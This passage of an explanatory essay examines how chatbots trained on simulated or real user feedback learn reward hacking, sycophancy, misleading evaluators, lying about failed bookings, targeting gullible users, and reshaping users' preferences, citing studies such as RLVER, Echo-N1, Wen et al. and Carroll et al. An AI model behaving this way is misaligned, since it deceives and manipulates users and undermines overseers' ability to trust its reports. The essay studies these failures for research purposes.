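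Most people recoil from this, and Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. Someone who thinks it is could answer that people are bad at predicting how they will feel, and imagine being bored on the ground when they would in fact be blissful. That answer has some force, but Ruth could accept that she would be blissful and still not want it, because she cares about her friend as well as her own feelings. If developers aren't sure who is right, they have a good reason not to build a machine whose choice nobody could reverse.

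Other simple goals lead to similar trouble. A machine told to minimise suffering could painlessly kill everyone. Hibbard tried to block this by having his machine count dead people as maximally unhappy, but that wouldn't stop it from keeping Ruth on the ground.

A powerful machine with the goal of satisfying people's desires might change those desires instead. A person's desires conflict with each other and with other people's, so changing them might be easier than satisfying them. Ruth doesn't want to lie on the ground, but that may not protect her, since the machine could make everyone want nothing else. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warns against an AI that fulfils our values by changing them.

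## Training chatbots on simulated emotions and on warmth

Hibbard's machine would have taken its reward from human happiness. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on a similar plan, but with users simulated by a second language model, which kept a running score of how they felt.

### An emotion score as the reward

The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, prepared 500 training scenarios. Each gives a simulated user a personality, a backstory and a hidden intention. The eight possible intentions include getting useful advice, having someone listen, and getting the other person to agree that the user did nothing wrong. The model that plays the user acts on the intention but is not allowed to reveal it.

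Suppose one simulated user is a copy of Ruth who has just quarrelled with her friend. A training conversation goes like this:

1. She describes the quarrel, and the chatbot replies.
2. The model playing her works out what the chatbot was trying to convey, whether the reply suits her hidden intention, and how she would feel about it. It then moves her emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points.
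3. It writes her next message to match the new score. She may become irritable or despairing when the score is low, and at 100 she says thank you and goodbye.
4. The conversation continues until she reaches 100, her score drops to the bottom, or she runs out of turns.

If $e_T$ is her score at the end, the chatbot's reward is

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

In an invented example, if her score starts at 40 and three replies change it by +8, -3 and +10, it ends at 55 and the reward is 0.55. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot on these rewards.

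The chatbot started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. On 100 new scenarios, its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, compared with 79.9 for GPT-4o. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the chatbot's results on a math test hardly changed. In everyday small talk, which was not part of the training, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, compared with 80.9 for GPT-4o.

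During training, the chatbot learned to praise users more and to express what the researchers call deep empathy, but it rarely gave advice. Their definition of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life. In one example, the supporter remembers crying secretly under a quilt in the last year of high school. A chatbot that wrote this would be inventing the memory, but the reply would still count as deep empathy under this definition.

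### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. Researchers normally call a reward verifiable when a program can check the answer, as it can with a math problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues use the word because the simulator follows fixed steps to derive each change in the score from the user's personality, her aims and the conversation so far. Anyone can read why the simulated Ruth lost three points, but they can't check whether three was the right number, because there is no real person whose feelings the score could match.

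By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, so the chatbot couldn't have memorised them. But if DeepSeek-V3 overrates some kind of reply, training would teach the chatbot to write it, and the test would then score it highly. In *Echo-N1*, a report on an AI companion, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that having one model both play the user and score the replies is a structural weakness. Their own evaluation uses separate models for these roles.

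The scores correlate strongly with a standard psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of how empathetic individual replies are. This is some evidence that the scores are meaningful, and it makes them a reasonable way to compare chatbots that haven't been trained to raise them. It is weaker evidence for chatbots that have, since a correlation can weaken once the score becomes the target. When Wang, Ma and colleagues looked for further evidence that their trained chatbots had improved, they again used language models as judges.

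They also built a harder simulator, whose users never reveal their hidden intention and cheer up only if a reply addresses it, whereas the ordinary simulated users sometimes felt better after general encouragement. The best chatbot scored 59.6 with the harder users, about 20 points less than with the ordinary ones. Training on the harder users didn't help. The resulting chatbot scored only 44.7 with them and 66.4 with the ordinary users, perhaps because reserved users give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. So developers have a practical reason to train on users who are easy to please and open about their feelings, even though many real users are reserved and hard to please.

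### How a chatbot exploits an empathy judge

Wang, Ma and colleagues hoped simulated users would help them avoid reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. They checked, for instance, that their chatbot wasn't earning higher scores just by writing more. The Echo-N1 team, at the company NatureSelect, repeatedly encountered reward hacking when they trained a chatbot to be empathetic and sound human.

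To make the chatbot sound human, the team first asked a leading language model whether a person or a machine had written each reply, and based the reward on its answers. The reward kept going up while the replies became strange. When the team tested several leading models on this question, GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%.

The team then trained two judges of their own, one that received only the reply and one that also received the conversation. They tested both on a collection of the strange replies. The reply-only judge classified 91% of them correctly, compared with 31% for the other. But in training, the chatbot exploited the reply-only judge by writing natural-sounding sentences that didn't follow from what the user had said, so only the judge that received the conversation was usable.

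Something similar happened when the team trained a chatbot for empathy. They fine-tuned a large reward model that outputs a single number, and on test pairs it picked the more empathetic reply 98% of the time. A smaller judge, which reasons in writing before comparing a reply with a reference answer, was right 93% of the time. But when the chatbot trained on the first model's scores, its replies started getting longer within a few steps and kept growing until they hit the maximum length. The better replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer, so it had learned to prefer longer replies regardless of content. Gao and colleagues had described the same kind of failure.

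The team delayed the reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 by rewarding the chatbot for beating a good reference answer instead of using the raw score. Basing the reward only on whether the chatbot won or lost, not on the margin, also helped. With the judge that reasons in writing, the reward rose steadily and the replies didn't get much longer.

The judge's 98% accuracy on a test set gave no protection because training searches for new replies, outside that set, that the judge will overrate. With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily, which is encouraging, but this result comes from a company's report on its own product and doesn't establish that users feel better.

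### Users who want to hear that they are right

A chatbot can also go wrong by giving users what they want. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this at Tsinghua University in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, using RLVER's simulated users. They counted 24.6% of these users as privately wanting validation, meaning they want to hear that they did nothing wrong. RLVER's own list of 500 users has 66 who want agreement that they are not at fault and 57 who want praise for what they did. Together these are 24.6% of the list, so the count probably includes both groups.

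The chatbot can't see what a user privately wants. It might learn to recognise the validation-seekers and agree only with them, or it might agree more readily with everybody, including users who would prefer the truth. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory of hidden context predicts that a learner will average over users it can't tell apart, but not how a chatbot trained this way would behave.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model Tencent used and varied only the share of validation-seekers, setting it to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They trained three times at each share except 12%, where they trained once. A newer Qwen model played the users.

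They then gave each chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half the posters to be at fault and half not. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster she wasn't in the wrong and mentioned no fault of hers. Two language models labelled the replies. On a sample where two human annotators agreed, the models gave the same label as the humans at least 96% of the time.

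Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without any validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, at 34% to 36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the rate rose by 3.1 points according to one labelling model and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. In some tests, the researchers added a sentence asking the chatbot to say directly if the poster was wrong. Across the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, training raised endorsement of posters at fault by 11 points when they asked for honesty and by 13 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Even before training, the request lowered endorsement by at most 4 points.

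#### A lower threshold for agreeing

A chatbot might start endorsing more people who are at fault because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it judges fault as well as before but agrees more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these possibilities.

Imagine that the chatbot gives each post a score for how blameless the poster seems, and endorses the poster if the score is above a threshold. Scores for blameless posters and for posters at fault follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Let $H$ be the share of blameless posters it endorses and $F$ the share of posters at fault it endorses. If $z$ converts a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve, then

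$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. A lower $c$ means the chatbot endorses people more readily.

Before training, the model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault. Since $z(0.61) = 0.28$ and $z(0.34) = -0.41$, this gives $d' = 0.69$ and $c = 0.07$. Based on one labelling model's labels, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. The table applies these changes to the original rates and compares the result with a hypothetical chatbot that endorses the same share of at-fault posters because it has become worse at distinguishing them from blameless ones.

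| | Endorses posters at fault | Endorses blameless posters | $d'$ | $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 34% | 61% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower threshold (half the users seek validation) | 50% | 79% | 0.81 | -0.39 |
| Worse discrimination (invented) | 50% | 61% | 0.28 | -0.14 |

Training moved the chatbots' results towards the second row. They endorsed more people of both kinds and distinguished the two kinds at least as well as before. The calculation assumes that the two curves have equal width. The researchers couldn't test this assumption because each run gave only one pair of rates.

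The chatbot had become less likely to tell people they were at fault, though it could still judge right and wrong in friendships as well as before. Developers therefore wouldn't fix the problem by teaching it more about right and wrong.

#### Why the threshold moved

Users' opening messages revealed little about what they privately wanted. The chatbot also rarely challenged users during training, so it had few chances to learn that some would have preferred to be challenged. In one analysis of the training conversations, the share of users it endorsed among those who wanted help with reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

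Zhang, Xie and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Chatbots trained with more validation-seekers drifted further from the original model, but among chatbots that had drifted equally far, those trained with more validation-seekers still endorsed posters more. The effect also remained when the researchers replaced the emotion score with an overall rating from a model that saw the conversation but not the user's profile. For posters who were at fault and asked for honesty, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% increased endorsement by 13 points with this rating, compared with 17 with the emotion score. However, the rating model could see how users reacted, so users' private wishes could still influence the reward.

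In another version, the researchers gave the chatbot each user's goal during training. The chatbot then endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It was stricter than the original model with posters at fault who stated other goals. Those who asked for honesty still got about 3 points more endorsement than before training. Giving the chatbot users' goals therefore mostly protected people who wanted something other than validation, but it didn't make the chatbot any better at distinguishing posters who were at fault from those who weren't. Most people don't say that they want validation, and Ruth might not have realised that she did.

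#### Tests that missed the change

A developer who relied on standard tests would not have noticed any of this. On a common test of sycophancy, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, even though their endorsement of posters who were at fault had risen by 6 to 25 points. A test of validation counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also tells the poster she was wrong. Scores on a test of emotional intelligence showed no pattern.

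Zhang, Xie and colleagues also examined empathetic chatbots that other teams had released. Five of the six that they could test were more likely than the models they started from to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. In one, the endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%, while in a released version of RLVER it rose by only 3 to 6 points. The researchers had predicted that two particular chatbots would show the effect, but only one clearly did. The chatbots also differ in data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show that validation-seekers caused the increases.

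The main experiment is stronger evidence of a cause, but it covers one family of chatbots and one family of simulators. The researchers repeated part of it with a Llama model and again found more endorsement, though endorsement also rose by 6 points in one Llama run without validation-seekers. One of the two labelling models had also played the users. The forum's verdicts are imperfect too, because its readers heard only the poster's side. The researchers found no reliable remedy. When they penalised endorsement during training, the results varied from run to run.

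### Training a chatbot to sound warm

Training without validation-seekers didn't raise endorsement, even though the chatbot was still learning to improve users' moods. This suggests a chatbot can learn to comfort people without learning to agree with them. But an experiment with no simulated users or emotion score found that a warmer tone alone can make a chatbot less accurate.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with people and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

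The warm models made more mistakes than the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues report an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, though the averages they give are mostly around 10 points or lower. On plain questions, the average increase was 7.4 points. When users mentioned a false belief, it was 11 points, and the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to confirm such beliefs. The increase was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, but only 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

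In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answers that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invites the user to explore an intriguing piece of history and says that declassified American documents support the idea of an escape.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

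The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the training process itself doesn't explain the extra mistakes. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the models may have learned a habit from human conversation, where people who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other. If so, a model that learns to write like a kind person may also learn to leave mistakes uncorrected. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The experiment also used models from 2024, and companies may use more careful training that rewards accuracy as well as warmth.

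Researchers still disagree about whether empathy makes chatbots less factual and reliable. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that it does not. Its empathy training uses a judge that scores how well the chatbot understood the user's situation, how warmly it wrote, and whether it met a need the user hadn't stated. The reward uses the harmonic mean of these scores, which stays low if any one is low, so a warm tone can't make up for misunderstanding the user.

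In a sample of 150 replies from the Tsinghua data, one human annotator found 52 that sounded warm and still named the poster's fault. Reply B does much the same when it offers Ruth sympathy and then asks what her friend might have meant. Developers who want replies like that probably have to reward candour directly, because neither a warm style nor a better mood guarantees it.

### What simulated users leave out

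When the Echo-N1 team's single-number reward model led a chatbot to write longer and longer replies, the score no longer reliably measured empathy. The Tsinghua result is harder to blame on bad measurement, because a simulated user has no feelings for her score to misrepresent. A chatbot that agreed with a user who wanted agreement gave her what her profile specified. Training a chatbot on even a perfect measure of Ruth's mood at the end of the chat could therefore make it agree too readily, if enough other users felt better for being told they were right.

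The simulation also ends when the chat does, so the simulated Ruth never has to decide whether to ring her friend the next morning. A reply that cheers her up gets the same reward whether it would save the friendship or end it. Tencent's researchers could add a second conversation set a week later, but a language model would have to guess how the friendship had gone, and the chatbot would learn from that guess.

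Developers also write what simulated users want into their profiles, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that real people often don't know what kind of support they need. Someone who says she likes enthusiastic replies may prefer calm, practical help when she is under stress. The researchers therefore have their judge infer what a user needs from the conversation instead of relying on what she says about herself. This might help Ruth if she doesn't realise she wants validation, but it could also lead a chatbot to overrule her when she sincerely asks for the truth.

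In a simulation, researchers can give half of the users a private wish for validation and hold everything else fixed, which they couldn't do with a company's real users. But the experiment can't show how many real users have that wish, or how strongly they reward a chatbot for satisfying it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues say that the effect they found depends on how much more the simulated users reward the replies they prefer. Real users might reward flattery less than simulated users do, because some would find it patronising, or more, because they come back to the chatbot that flatters them.

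A company could still run the Tsinghua test on its own chatbot by checking how often it endorses people who are at fault and have asked for honesty. The condition in which endorsement didn't rise would be harder to copy, because it had no validation-seekers and a company can't remove all of them from its users. The same person's wishes can also change, as Ruth might want validation at night but the truth the next morning.

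## When the learner misleads or changes the people it learns from

In the Tencent and Tsinghua experiments, each simulated user's private wish stayed fixed for the whole conversation, but real people's wishes change. A chatbot that learns from Ruth's ratings also talks to her every evening, so it can affect those ratings by influencing what she believes, how she judges its replies and what she wants.

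The chatbot could therefore get a better rating without a better outcome in four ways. It could deceive Ruth, for example by telling her it sent her friend an apology when the message failed. It could flatter her, as reply A does. It could single out users who are easily pleased, perhaps giving reply A only to people who sound lonely and reply B to everyone else. Or it could change her by criticizing her friends until she prefers its company to theirs.

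Ruth would rate the chatbot honestly in all four cases, so more careful reports wouldn't solve the problem. These cases can arise without the chatbot planning them, because training makes replies like those that earned high ratings more common, whatever the reason for the ratings.

### Evaluators who approve of wrong answers

The robotic hand that seemed to grasp an object by blocking its evaluators' view is an early example from 2017. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Wang and colleagues group such camera tricks with rewriting a test because both interfere with what evaluators can observe, whereas flattery exploits what evaluators like.

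In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could have a similar effect on people who judge text. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each one. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

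For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved of their outputs more often and made more mistakes.

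| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

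The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers instead trained models on whether outputs were correct, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained one invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them.

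These were small models with 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. But Wen and colleagues could measure the problem only because each question had a known answer. Someone who judges a reply to Ruth's message has no passage to check it against. If a chatbot were trained on such judgements, it could become better at seeming to understand her, and people could mistake the evaluators' approval for evidence that it did.

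### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot can flatter people without giving them a false belief about what it has done. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Reply A resembles the replies this model gave.

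The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

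Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

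The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

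OpenAI's evidence that the thumbs-up button caused the episode is weaker than it is often made out to be. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the button's signal while keeping the other changes. User feedback also helped the company notice the problem. People who liked individual replies could still dislike the model after a few days, so the timing of the feedback may have mattered as much as its source.

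### What flattering advice does to people

OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for it to show how flattery affects people's lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

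Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes two of them. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that said they were at fault. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. For the imagined conflicts, the differences were about 2 points and 1.5 points. Yet in both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

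This is close to Ruth's situation. It also means that developers who train on quality ratings will favour replies that make people less likely to apologise. The experiments suggest this happens because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. Such a chatbot could have told Ruth nothing false and still left out what her friend might have meant.

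These results rest on what participants said they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. Some participants in the live experiment may have been right about their conflict, so their added confidence would not have been a mistake. The comparison was also only between two chatbots, so part of the difference could come from the candid one making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice.

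Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper about delusions that develop in conversations with chatbots, cites research by Moore and colleagues which found that conversations tended to continue for longer when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusion or told the user that they had some grand significance. The endorsement may have kept people talking, or people with stronger delusions may have talked for longer and drawn more endorsement from the chatbot. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that students who considered their AI tools more sycophantic also depended on them more and had less autonomy, but this too is only an association.

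### Singling out the users who are easily pleased

If most users dislike flattery, their ratings may protect the few who reward it, but only if the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart.

Suppose a share $q$ of users rates a harmful reply higher than a good one, by $g$ points, while everyone else rates it $l$ points lower. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, the harmful reply changes its average rating by

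$$qg - (1-q)l$$

With $q = 0.02$ and $g = l = 1$, this is $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$, so training would discourage the reply. But if the chatbot can recognise the 2% and gives the harmful reply only to them, the change is $qg = +0.02$. This is small, but it is positive however rare such users are.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can produce this strategy. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users asked a therapy chatbot about something they were tempted to do, such as taking drugs. A minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and gave more sensible feedback.

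Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the description of susceptible users as gullible with other differences between the groups. In the Tsinghua experiment, users' opening messages gave little indication of who wanted validation, and the chatbot became more agreeable with everyone. These results suggest that giving a chatbot more information about its users could protect most of them while concentrating the harm on a few.

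A company would struggle to notice this, because with 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations.

In a different set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book tickets for users with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. As another safeguard, the researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

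Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful replies. They argue that this doesn't matter much, because their result requires only a small minority of real people to behave this way in some situations. That seems plausible for people who want encouragement for a bad habit. But the signs real users give may be harder to learn than those in a written profile.

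The experiment is also relevant to whether the person who writes a message should rate the replies. A chatbot usually has no information about the hired evaluator who will rate it, so training can teach it only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Training on Ruth's ratings can teach it to exploit her particular weaknesses, because it has a good deal of information about her.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

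Suppose the chatbot persuades Ruth over many evenings, without lying to her or flattering her, that friends are more trouble than they are worth. By spring she prefers the chatbot's company and gives it excellent ratings, which accurately describe how she now feels.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics to cover this. The standard set-up has a single reward function $R$. In theirs, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's action $a_t$ at time $t$ can alter both the outside world $s$ and the person, according to the probabilities

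$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Two versions of Ruth can therefore give the same evening different scores, and developers have to decide whose scores count.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chatbot can either encourage Ruth's friendships on both Monday and Tuesday evening or disparage her friends on both. At first, Ruth gives an encouraging evening 4 points and a disparaging one 1 point. If the chatbot disparages her friends on Monday, she changes, and by Tuesday she would give an encouraging evening 0 points and a disparaging one 10. Both before and after this change, she would give an evening without the chatbot 3 points.

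| Whose scores count | Encourage her friendships | Run down her friends | No chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth before any change | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6 |
| Ruth after the change | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 |
| Ruth as she is on each evening | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 6 |

Scoring each evening by how Ruth feels that evening favours running down her friends, because the high score on Tuesday more than makes up for the low one on Monday. This happens even though the method seems fair, since Ruth is the one living through each evening. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do something similar when they maximise clicks over time. They also prove a result for a simple case in which a person can change once and never change back. If some policy earns a higher average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, every policy that maximises total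 reward over a long enough period will change the person.

Asking Ruth for her verdict at the end is even worse, because she gives the chatbot 20 points if it has changed her and 8 if it hasn't. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this, because people judge a reply after reading it and the reply can affect their judgement.

Developers could use only Ruth's original scores. In the table, this protects her friendships, but it can also prevent changes for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone named Charlie who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

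A person's original wishes can also lead him into a life he hates. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. He becomes a poet and loathes it. A machine that kept acting on his original ambition would push him to become a poet and then to remain one.

Looking only one step ahead would also protect Ruth in this example, since on Monday an encouraging evening earns 4 and a disparaging one earns 1. But it fails when the benefit comes first and the harm later, as with Reply A. Carroll and colleagues mention clickbait, which gets attention today and loses people's trust over time. They compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each one either permits influence people might reasonably object to or is so cautious that the machine can often do nothing.

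Collecting new ratings from Ruth in spring wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would sincerely ask for more of the same. How she judges may have changed along with what she wants. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites research by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which interacting with AI systems altered people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements. If a chatbot changes how Ruth interprets her friend's moods, or her own, she may describe the same feeling differently in spring than she did in winter.

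### People who learn to want less

People's preferences can also adapt without anyone persuading them. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, not because he has learned anything about them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

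The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar problem about poverty and oppression. People who have lived with hardship for a long time may stop hoping for what they can't get and take pleasure in small mercies. If they say they are satisfied, a government that measures only satisfaction will conclude that they need little help.

A value learner could make the same mistake. If Ruth's friend never rang back, Ruth might tell herself that she had never cared much about the friendship, and the chatbot would have no reason to suggest another call. A machine could also lower people's expectations itself, if changing their desires were easier than satisfying them.

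But dismissing contentment too readily is also dangerous. A man who has lived with an illness for years may have found other things to enjoy, and an outsider who calls his satisfaction "adaptive" may be failing to imagine his life. Even the fox is probably better off not longing for the grapes. Low expectations matter most when somebody could change the circumstances that produced them, because taking the satisfaction at face value then removes a reason to change those circumstances.

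### Telling good advice from manipulation

Good advice changes people. A teacher gives her students interests they didn't have, and a therapist may help a patient stop wanting something that harms him. If reply B works, Ruth will be less angry and more willing to ring her friend. A chatbot that avoided all influence couldn't teach or comfort anyone, so developers need some way to separate acceptable influence from manipulation.

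The numbers in the table can't supply it, because the same scores could describe a child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it, and most people would approve of the child's teacher. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a different story about the same mathematical problem can make an influence seem desirable. The difference must lie in something the scores leave out.

A person's later approval doesn't reliably show that influence was acceptable, although it is commonly suggested as a test. The piano student approves afterwards, but so does Ruth in spring. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is happy with her old diet. She approves in the end because the assistant changed the attitude that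 would have made her object.

Requiring consent beforehand protects Alice, and it protects Ruth if she values her friends at the start. But it would rule out many piano lessons and let a machine push the would-be poet into a life he will hate. It is also hard to consent to a change one can't yet imagine, as Paul argued about having a child.

One could require both earlier and later approval. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version of this, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ passes only if every version of the person that the machine could bring about expects at least as much from it as from a machine that does nothing:

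$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

In Ruth's example, only leaving her alone passes. Her original self gives a chatbot that criticizes her friends a 2, below the 6 for no chatbot. The Ruth who has turned against her friends gives a chatbot that encourages her friendships a 0. It seems wrong to let that Ruth veto good advice when she would exist only if the chatbot had manipulated her. But to ignore her, developers would first have to decide which changes count as manipulation, and the rule was supposed to spare them that decision.

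Another approach is to look at how the influence works and ask whether it would still affect Ruth if she knew everything about it. She would probably still find reply B useful after learning that it mentioned her friend's point of view to help her judge the quarrel fairly. But she would probably stop listening to the chatbot if she learned that it belittled her friends because lonely users give higher ratings. This test also catches selective omission, which a ban on false statements would miss. However, it depends on Ruth's reaction, and someone a chatbot has already won over may not mind learning how it did so.

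Developers could also test the chatbot without relying on the user's reaction, by giving it the same dilemma from two users who differ only in how easily they are persuaded and comparing the advice. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their model answered the two users differently. Some differences would be harmless, since an anxious person may need gentler wording. But whether someone should start taking drugs again doesn't depend on how gullible he is, so if the chatbot encourages only the gullible user to do it, the advice is probably aimed at getting a good rating.

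## Ways to learn more reliably from what people report

Giving a chatbot the same dilemma from two users can expose manipulation, but it doesn't show how either user feels. To learn that, developers need better evidence than a click. They also need a way to train on that evidence without rewarding the chatbot for distorting it.

### Asking nearer the time

Ruth remembers the phone call as lovely, though it was strained for twenty of its twenty-five minutes. Momentary sampling, also called experience sampling, avoids most of this error because it leaves her little to remember. Her phone buzzes at random times of day, and each time she notes what she is doing and how she feels. Over several weeks, her answers show fairly well which activities and people go with good or bad feelings.

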